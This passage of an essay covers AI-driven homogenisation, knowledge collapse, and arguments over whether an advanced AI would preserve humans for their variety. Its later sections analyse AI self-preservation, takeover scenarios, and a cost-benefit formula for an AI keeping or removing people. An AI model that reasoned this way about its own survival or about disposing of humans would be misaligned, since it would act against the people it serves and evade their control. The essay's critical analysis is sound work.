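The study also suggests that the models had learned biases people already held. Before ChatGPT launched, the average errors of people and models across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87. Both overestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions by about 25 percentage points. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28. Neither correlation is reliable, because there were only five areas and few later questions in each. The first could also be inflated because people and models were judged against the same outcomes, so a run of surprising failures in technology would make both look too optimistic. If the finding holds, consulting a model may reinforce a common human mistake.

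### How people who opt out keep variety alive

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, explain why people might accept AI output that does not quite suit them. Suppose applicants' tastes in cover letters range from formal to lively, with most near the middle. An AI that knows this distribution writes the average letter unless it gets instructions. An applicant can describe what they want, but describing it more precisely takes more effort. The AI combines the applicant's imprecise description with the average:

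letter = w × description + (1 − w) × average

The weight w rises towards 1 as the description becomes more precise. Each applicant minimises the expected squared mismatch between the letter and their taste, plus the effort of describing that taste. They can instead write exactly the letter they want, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

Let tastes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If each unit of information costs as much as a squared mismatch of 1, and so does writing alone, the formulas divide applicants as follows:

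| Distance from the average taste | Share of applicants | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.87 | 61% | Accept the average letter |
| 0.87 to 1.45 | 24% | Give the AI instructions |
| Above 1.45 | 15% | Write the letter alone |

The variance of the letters falls to about 71% of the variance of tastes, and the 15% of people who write alone account for more than three quarters of the variance in the letters. The letters fit worst for people whose tastes are just below 0.87 from the average, because they differ noticeably from it but not enough to make giving instructions worth the effort.

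The next model is trained on these letters, so its estimate of the range of people's tastes is too narrow, and it becomes harder to steer. More people settle for the average, which narrows the following model's data again. If everyone has to use the AI and everyone's taste is within a certain distance of the average, all the letters eventually become identical. Unlike ordinary model collapse, this decline can happen even if the AI learns its training data perfectly.

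Variety does not disappear if people can opt out of using the AI. If the AI could write only the average letter, the squared mismatch for an applicant at distance d from the average would be d², so everyone more than 1 from the average would write alone. In the example, that is 32% of applicants, and their letters would preserve 80% of the original variance. Castro and colleagues prove that when people can opt out, variety never falls below some positive level. In their simulations, variety often rises and falls in cycles. People with unusual tastes stop using the AI, their work makes the next model more varied, and they return because the new model suits them better.

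The protection weakens if people lose the skill to work alone. If the effort of writing alone rose from 1 to 4, only the 5% of applicants more than 2 standard deviations from the average would leave an AI that wrote only average letters, preserving 26% of the original variance. If the effort rose to 9, only 0.3% would leave, preserving about 3%.

People with the rarest tastes opt out of using the AI, provided that working without it is about equally hard for everyone. If working without it is much harder for people with rarer tastes, the most unusual people keep using the AI. Less variety then survives, and it comes from moderately unusual people who opt out.

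Developers can also choose whose work to train on. In a simulation where everyone used AI, replacing 1% of each model's training data with work from the people with the rarest tastes left the variance at 0.57, down from an original 1. Replacing 50% with work from people near the average left it at 0.05, because the AI already produced similar work.

Doshi and Hauser's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people with unusual tastes will opt out of using AI. The writers who scored highest on a separate creativity test gained little from AI ideas, yet they asked for them as often as everyone else. Of the writers with access to AI ideas, 88% took at least one. This is only a loose test of the theory, because creative people do not necessarily have unusual tastes and asking for an idea took almost no effort.

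The theory also assumes that every letter is equally good and that people differ only in taste. A lively letter does not help an employer notice that its screening model misjudges career gaps. A theory can account for such mistakes only if it includes knowledge that can be right or wrong.

### Knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. For example, a book that is still in a library can be lost in practice if nobody thinks it is worth opening.

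In Peterson's simulation, 25 people repeatedly choose between traditional learning, a cheaper AI and neither. Traditional learning draws on the full range of knowledge, while the AI offers only the part within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. Public knowledge consists of the latest 100 samples. People earn more when they bring public knowledge closer to the truth, and they use earlier results to estimate which method is worth paying for.

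When AI had no price advantage, public knowledge after nine generations was 0.09 from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half price. These figures depend on the assumption that each new generation treats the knowledge it inherits as the full range. Without that assumption, people lost some rare knowledge, but the loss did not keep growing.

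In both Peterson's model and that of Castro and colleagues, people's choices can stop the decline, but for different reasons. In Peterson's model, rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, so people return to traditional learning if they notice its value soon enough. The people who preserve this knowledge are those who expect the most from original work, and they need not have unusual tastes. In the model of Castro and colleagues, people stop using the AI because its output doesn't suit them, and nobody has to notice what society is losing. Peterson's model is more relevant to robustness because, in it, losing rare knowledge makes the public wrong as well as uniform.

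A newer model gives a reason to expect the problem to grow as AI improves. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that people who work out their own problems also add a little to general knowledge. For example, a shopkeeper who investigates falling sales may learn something useful to other shops. AI advice replaces that effort. According to *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), the Stone Center's summary of the work, moderately accurate AI can leave society better off, but very accurate AI does more harm than good in the model. If general knowledge falls below a critical level, people have less reason to learn, so it falls further.

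*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result depends on how strongly people cut their effort in response to AI, which the modelers did not measure. They also assume that AI cannot create general knowledge. This is already false in mathematics, where AI systems have solved famous open problems. The model is more plausible for local facts that nobody records unless a person looks for them.

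People may be able to avoid the decline while still using AI. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of Rogers' paradox. The paradox is that being able to copy others easily need not make a population more successful, because copying becomes less reliable as fewer people learn for themselves. The paradox remained when the simulation included an AI that tracked the population's average, but disappeared when people could work out the answer themselves after a copied one failed.

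### What preserving human variety would require

A system can keep the same number of people but very little of their variety. Suppose a thousand recruiters make independent errors of the same typical size as an AI's. If each moves their score halfway towards the AI's, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and by the formula for averages they count as about two independent recruiters. If they move a quarter of the way, they count as about ten. The AI's share of each score matters far more than whether there are a thousand recruiters or ten thousand.

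A society would need living people who do some of their work without AI to preserve useful variety. An archive of old writing can't respond to a new kind of career gap or reject a bad recommendation. People who use AI for everything can't reliably do these things either, once they have lost the skill to work alone. Keeping that skill takes regular practice, and people would probably need to be paid for it, since any individual may save time by accepting the AI's answer.

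People's differences also have to reach the system. Recruiters have to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and that judgement has to help decide who gets an interview. Developers have to train models on writers' work. Castro and colleagues assume that everything people produce without AI enters the next model's training data, and note that variety would decline faster if only some of it did.

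Checking that a person wrote a text does not show whether its ideas came from an AI model. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes an article about them. Software that detects AI writing would classify the article as human-written, even though the model chose the films. Developers who want new information would have to know how people reached their views as well as who wrote the text.

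Researchers would also have to look for the people whose views differ most from the model's and check that those differences contain information, unlike a loan officer's tendency to approve more loans on sunny days.

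## Arguments that advanced AI would preserve people for their variety

Keeping human judgement independent of AI takes effort. Some writers argue that an advanced AI would make that effort itself, because it would need people's variety. They reason that an AI with long-term goals would have reason to protect those goals against shocks it cannot foresee. Variety protects against such shocks because a threat that defeats one kind of mind or machine may leave another unharmed. These writers conclude that the AI would keep people if they supplied variety it could not get more easily elsewhere.

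Nobody can test this prediction directly, since no AI has yet been in a position to choose whether to preserve people. But readers can still check whether the argument's steps follow, and whether they lead to a future people would want.

### Whether an AI would want insurance

The claim that an AI would protect its goals rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that even agents that place no value on their own survival would usually have some reason to survive. An AI that only wanted to prove theorems, for example, would still need working computers.

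*The Veto Variable* also cites Gallow's weaker conclusion that agents with randomly chosen desires would only lean towards such choices. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that an AI might have other goals, such as respecting human preferences, that conflict with preserving itself. An AI that respected human preferences would already have a reason to keep people, so the argument from variety matters most for an AI that doesn't care about people at all.

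*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the premise for language models, arguing that they produce output for people's purposes and have no drive of their own to survive. It also argues that no possible computer could work out which action best serves a realistic goal. If this is right, an AI has no motive to insure itself or to get rid of people. But an AI can have a reason to survive without an inborn drive. If somebody tells it to run a company for 20 years, it would fail if it were destroyed in the second year, and it can see this without calculating every consequence.

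### People as a backup

According to a commenter in 2012, Vernor Vinge said that people could serve as a backup for machines, and he compared life to computer code whose parts rely on one another so heavily that it is very hard to remove every dependency. A society of machines might not discover how it relied on people until they were gone.

AI depends on people in some obvious ways today. The research group AI Impacts points out in an article that people run the power plants AI needs, and that AI chips last only about five to seven years. Replacements come from a supply chain with few companies at each stage, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone without first proving that it could do all this work would risk finding that it couldn't. Testing this secretly would be difficult, because people would probably notice an AI running its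 own chip factory. A commenter objects that the article ignores partial solutions that an AI would find if it were really trying.

This is the best-supported reason for an AI to keep people, but it depends more on their labour than on their variety, since a thousand engineers with identical opinions could keep a chip factory running. The reason may also be temporary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI bent on preserving itself would probably honour a deal with people only until it could manage without them.

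The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody describes a role that could last longer. A severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics, might disable an AI's computers and robots together but leave human brains unharmed. Human caretakers could then improvise repairs. In this version people are valuable because they fail for different reasons than machines do, and they would serve as a backup, as removing tassels by hand did after the corn blight. A. Nobody concedes that an AI could almost certainly build systems that do the same job, so people would at most be an extra layer of protection.

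To serve as a backup for an AI, people would also have to restore one with the same goals. If all the machines vanished, people might build new ones, but the new machines might not share the lost AI's goals. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would gain nothing from a successor that wanted to cure diseases. It would have to leave a copy of itself and give people a reason to restart it. The writer A. Nobody suggests that people who depended on the AI for comfort and safety would want it back, but admits that a breakdown might lead them to start thinking for themselves.

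### People as a source of surprises

*AI Needs Us?* argues that people are worth preserving because they are hard to predict. It borrows an example from physics, where predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table. Human society is far more complicated than a billiard table, so an AI might have to watch people to learn what they would do.

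However, something can be hard to predict without being worth watching. A critic of *AI Needs Us?* objected that an AI could also keep learning forever by computing more digits of pi, and might want people's atoms to build bigger computers. Its author replied that society is more complex than pi and therefore more worth studying. The critic answered that an AI could design things to be interesting, and that these would probably be more interesting than anything that merely happened to exist.

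*Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026), a blog post, argues that people's unexpected behavior could help an AI find its own errors. An AI that learns only from data it has generated cannot easily discover where its picture of the world is wrong. People act for reasons outside the AI's control, so each failed prediction about them could expose a mistaken assumption. Training involves a similar need for an outside source of correction. But weather, animals and other AIs could also surprise an AI, and a mistake about people may reveal little about anything else.

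It is also unclear how many people the AI would need. If it watched people to learn how often its confident predictions failed, a random sample of 10,000 would give the failure rate to within about one percentage point, and a million would give it to within a tenth of a point. Billions more would add little, except for very rare behaviour. A sample of a million would probably miss something that only one person in a hundred million does.

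### Keeping an option open

In 2023 the economist James Miller and three co-authors published an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. They argue that an AI that expects to learn a great deal should keep its options open, because it may later discover a use for people, and bringing them back could take more resources than keeping them. Several of their other arguments have little to do with variety. They suggest, for example, that the AI might be in a simulation that tests its behaviour, or might one day meet aliens who disapprove of extermination.

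This argument works even if no one can name the shock that people would protect against, as long as people might be useful someday and preserving them until then takes few enough resources. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tried to estimate the resources needed. At 10 tons of material per person, space habitats for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and Turchin puts the easily available solid material in the inner solar system at about twice the Earth's mass. Housing everybody would therefore take less than one part in 100 billion of that material.

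The estimate leaves out energy, computing and the AI's time, and it applies only to an AI that can already build on that scale. It also assumes that people leave the Earth, which Turchin considers a valuable source of material for an AI trying to expand quickly. Still, it gives some reason to think that the amount of material needed would not determine whether a very powerful AI preserved people.

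The value of waiting also falls as the AI learns. If it investigated thoroughly and still had no use for people, keeping the option open would be worth much less. Miller and colleagues give a reason to delay an irreversible decision, which is weaker than a reason to preserve people indefinitely.

### Whether an AI could design something better

The most direct reply to these arguments is on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which says that a superintelligence could design AI minds that are more varied than people and take fewer resources to run. The book argues that people would survive for their usefulness only if they were the best way to satisfy something the AI wants. The site also accuses optimists of starting with the outcome they want and then inventing reasons for an AI to choose it.

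People do not have to be the best option to be useful as insurance. In the formula for combining judgements, a weaker judge still helps if the correlation between the two judges' errors is below the ratio of the better judge's error size to the weaker judge's. This condition is hard to meet when the gap in ability is large. If people's errors were 100 times as large as the AI's, the correlation would have to be below 0.01. People are more plausible as a physical backup than as advisers, because a backup only has to work when the AI does not.

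Minds designed by one AI might also share its blind spots. If the designer has never considered some kind of threat, it may train all the minds on data that leaves the threat out, or reject the ones that worry about it. Today's models share many errors even when different companies make them, though their developers mostly aimed for accuracy rather than variety.

An AI could create minds partly at random, without knowing which variety it lacked. Suppose it has overlooked a threat, and each new mind has an independent 1% chance of noticing it. With 500 minds, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The AI would still have to recognise the warning, as it would if the warning came from a person. If 5% of the minds also raise false alarms, it will receive about 25 of those and perhaps five warnings about the real threat.

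Random changes do not help if a feature all the minds share prevents them from detecting the threat. People have an advantage because they existed before the AI, so its design mistakes cannot have shaped how their brains work. However, people are not fully independent of the AI. An AI trained on human writing may have learned human mistakes, and people who grow up under its guidance may learn its mistakes.

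It may be possible to give AI minds separate origins too. *Another Kind of Diversity*, an essay published by Edge, proposes leaving some AIs to educate themselves in places such as the surface of the Moon or deep ocean trenches, without human guidance or contact. The proposal was meant to help people learn from unfamiliar minds, but an advanced AI could use the same method to protect itself. The AI would still choose where each mind started and what it was made of, so some of its assumptions might survive in them. No experiment has shown whether minds raised this way would be more independent than people.

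Independent AI minds could also be dangerous to the AI that made them. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) points out that one superintelligence might be able to predict another only by carrying out all of the other's reasoning. Miller and colleagues warn that agents an AI creates might develop their own goals and turn against it. Restricting the new minds would make them safer but could remove the differences that made them useful. People might be a safer source of independent judgement because they are less capable. The reply that an AI could design varied minds itself does not take this into account.

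The reply shows that people are unlikely to be the best source of variety in general, but it does not prove that designed minds could replace every kind of independence people have. An AI that took unknown threats seriously might keep both designed minds and people, if keeping people was safe enough and took few enough resources.

### Archives, simulations and small populations

An AI with the goal of preserving human variety might not keep eight billion people alive. Turchin compares several ways of preserving humanity, which would require very different amounts of resources.

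| What the AI keeps | Material needed, by Turchin's estimates | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Data about people | A few milligrams | Anybody able to act |
| A small group in a space base | Several thousand tons or less | Rare skills and large industries |
| Everybody, in space habitats | About 100 billion tons | The Earth's natural environment |
| The Earth and everyone on it | 6 × 10²¹ tons | Little |

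Stored data about people would preserve much of the option that Miller and colleagues describe. Turchin asks an AI that decides to kill people to do it reversibly, by freezing their brains or storing detailed scans. If the AI could later recreate people from those records, it would have little reason to keep them alive. But an archive could not repair a power station after a solar flare, and simulated people would need working computers to run on.

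Simulations may also fail to reveal an AI's mistakes. If the AI builds simulated people from its own theory of human behaviour, they will act as the theory predicts, even where it is wrong. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* similarly argues that even if an AI could simulate people, it would need the originals to check the simulation against. Detailed brain scans might avoid this problem by copying people without relying on a theory of how they behave. *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* accepts that accurate simulations that needed few resources would remove this reason to preserve living people.

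A small population could do some things that records cannot. A random group of 5,000 people would almost certainly include someone with a trait found in one person in 1,000, but would have only a 5% chance of including someone with a trait found in one in 100,000. The AI could choose people for rare traits it knew were useful, but not for traits whose value it had not yet discovered.

The size of the preserved population would matter most if the AI wanted people to rebuild its machines. Five thousand caretakers might replace damaged parts with stored spares, but they could not do the work of the thousands of specialists needed to make modern chips. A population large enough to rebuild that industry would need schools, factories and considerable freedom to organise itself.

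### When people are a threat as well as a backup

People who could rebuild an AI's computers could also build a rival AI or switch off the original. *The Veto Variable* argues that people are a liability to an AI trying to secure almost any goal. An AI that wants to protect its goals could therefore keep people as insurance or remove them as a danger.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let s be the chance, over some period, of a disaster that disables the AI but spares people. Let b be the share of such disasters that the AI's other backups would survive, and q the chance that people would restore the AI if those backups failed. Let c be the cost of keeping people and h the added chance that they ruin the AI's plans, with c measured as a share of everything the AI hopes to achieve. Keeping people is then worthwhile if

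s(1 − b)q > c + h

As an invented example, suppose s is 1%, b is 90% and q is 10%. People are then worth keeping only if c and h add up to less than one in 10,000. If better backups raise b to 99.9%, the limit drops to one in a million. Turchin's estimate of materials would put c at only about one in 100 billion, so the danger from people would matter far more than the resources needed to house them.

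Turchin argues that an AI could protect itself from people without killing anyone. Trying to exterminate them would provoke resistance and make a shutdown more likely, whereas an AI that had made itself indestructible would have nothing to fear. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* says people would be a threat only for the first few seconds, until the AI had copied itself across the internet and stopped the development of rivals. That timing is a guess, and it underestimates how long an AI might depend on human-run power plants and factories.

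As an AI becomes more secure, people might pose less danger to it, but it would also need them less as a backup. An AI that no human group could harm would probably have other ways to survive a solar flare. Turchin claims that people's small usefulness would always outweigh the small gain from killing them, but doesn't establish this. Both could become tiny, and the AI's decision would depend on which was larger.

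### Useful people may not be free

An AI that kept people for their variety might still treat them badly. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on the companion site, compares people in this position to chickens. Farmers need hens for eggs, so they crowd them into factory farms and breed them to lay faster. An AI that valued something about people could likewise clone the most useful ones and store them using as few resources as possible. The page argues that an AI would have to care about people at least a little to treat them well.

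The comparison with crowded hens is weaker for an AI that wanted independent judgement. Hens still lay eggs when crowded, but people whose every thought the AI controlled could not usefully check its mistakes. The writer A. Nobody imagines a small group of caretakers with strict limits on having children and an upbringing designed to make rebellion unthinkable, but recognises that too much control could leave them unable to handle an emergency. An AI that kept people for their variety would therefore have some reason to leave them room to think, but much less reason to make them comfortable. Several isolated settlements, each facing different hardships, might produce more variety than one prosperous society.

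Protection based on usefulness also ends when a cheaper substitute arrives. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines took over much of their work. The horses could still have been employed at some lower wage, but it would not have covered the cost of their feed.

An AI that cared about people could preserve them without any of these calculations. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could ensure humanity's survival using very few of its resources, but would do so only if it cared somewhat about humanity's interests. Training on human writing might give it that much concern. People might survive this way and still never regain control of their future, as the title suggests. On the companion site, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us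 alive?* calls such survival scenarios niche and argues that a smarter-than-human AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

### Why people might keep human roles anyway

People can decide to preserve human roles without predicting what a superintelligence would want. An employer might ask recruiters to judge some applications before seeing the AI's scores, to catch mistakes or give rejected applicants another chance. A government might keep enough engineers to run a power grid by hand in case the software fails. These choices make sense if their benefits to people justify their costs, even if no AI would make the same choices.

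People can also shape what AI systems do. Schwitzgebel proposes designing superintelligent AI to be humble about its conclusions, cautious about disruptive actions and unwilling to act without support from others. Humility alone would not guarantee people a role, since the AI could question itself by imagining another superintelligence that disagreed. Developers would have to require it to seek people's support too. Schwitzgebel presents this design as a goal people should pursue, and does not claim that an AI would adopt it out of self-interest.

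Basing policy on the prediction that an AI would value human variety could be risky. If people gave up control for that reason and the prediction was wrong, they might be unable to regain it. Keeping control unnecessarily might reduce efficiency, but people could still hand over more decisions later.
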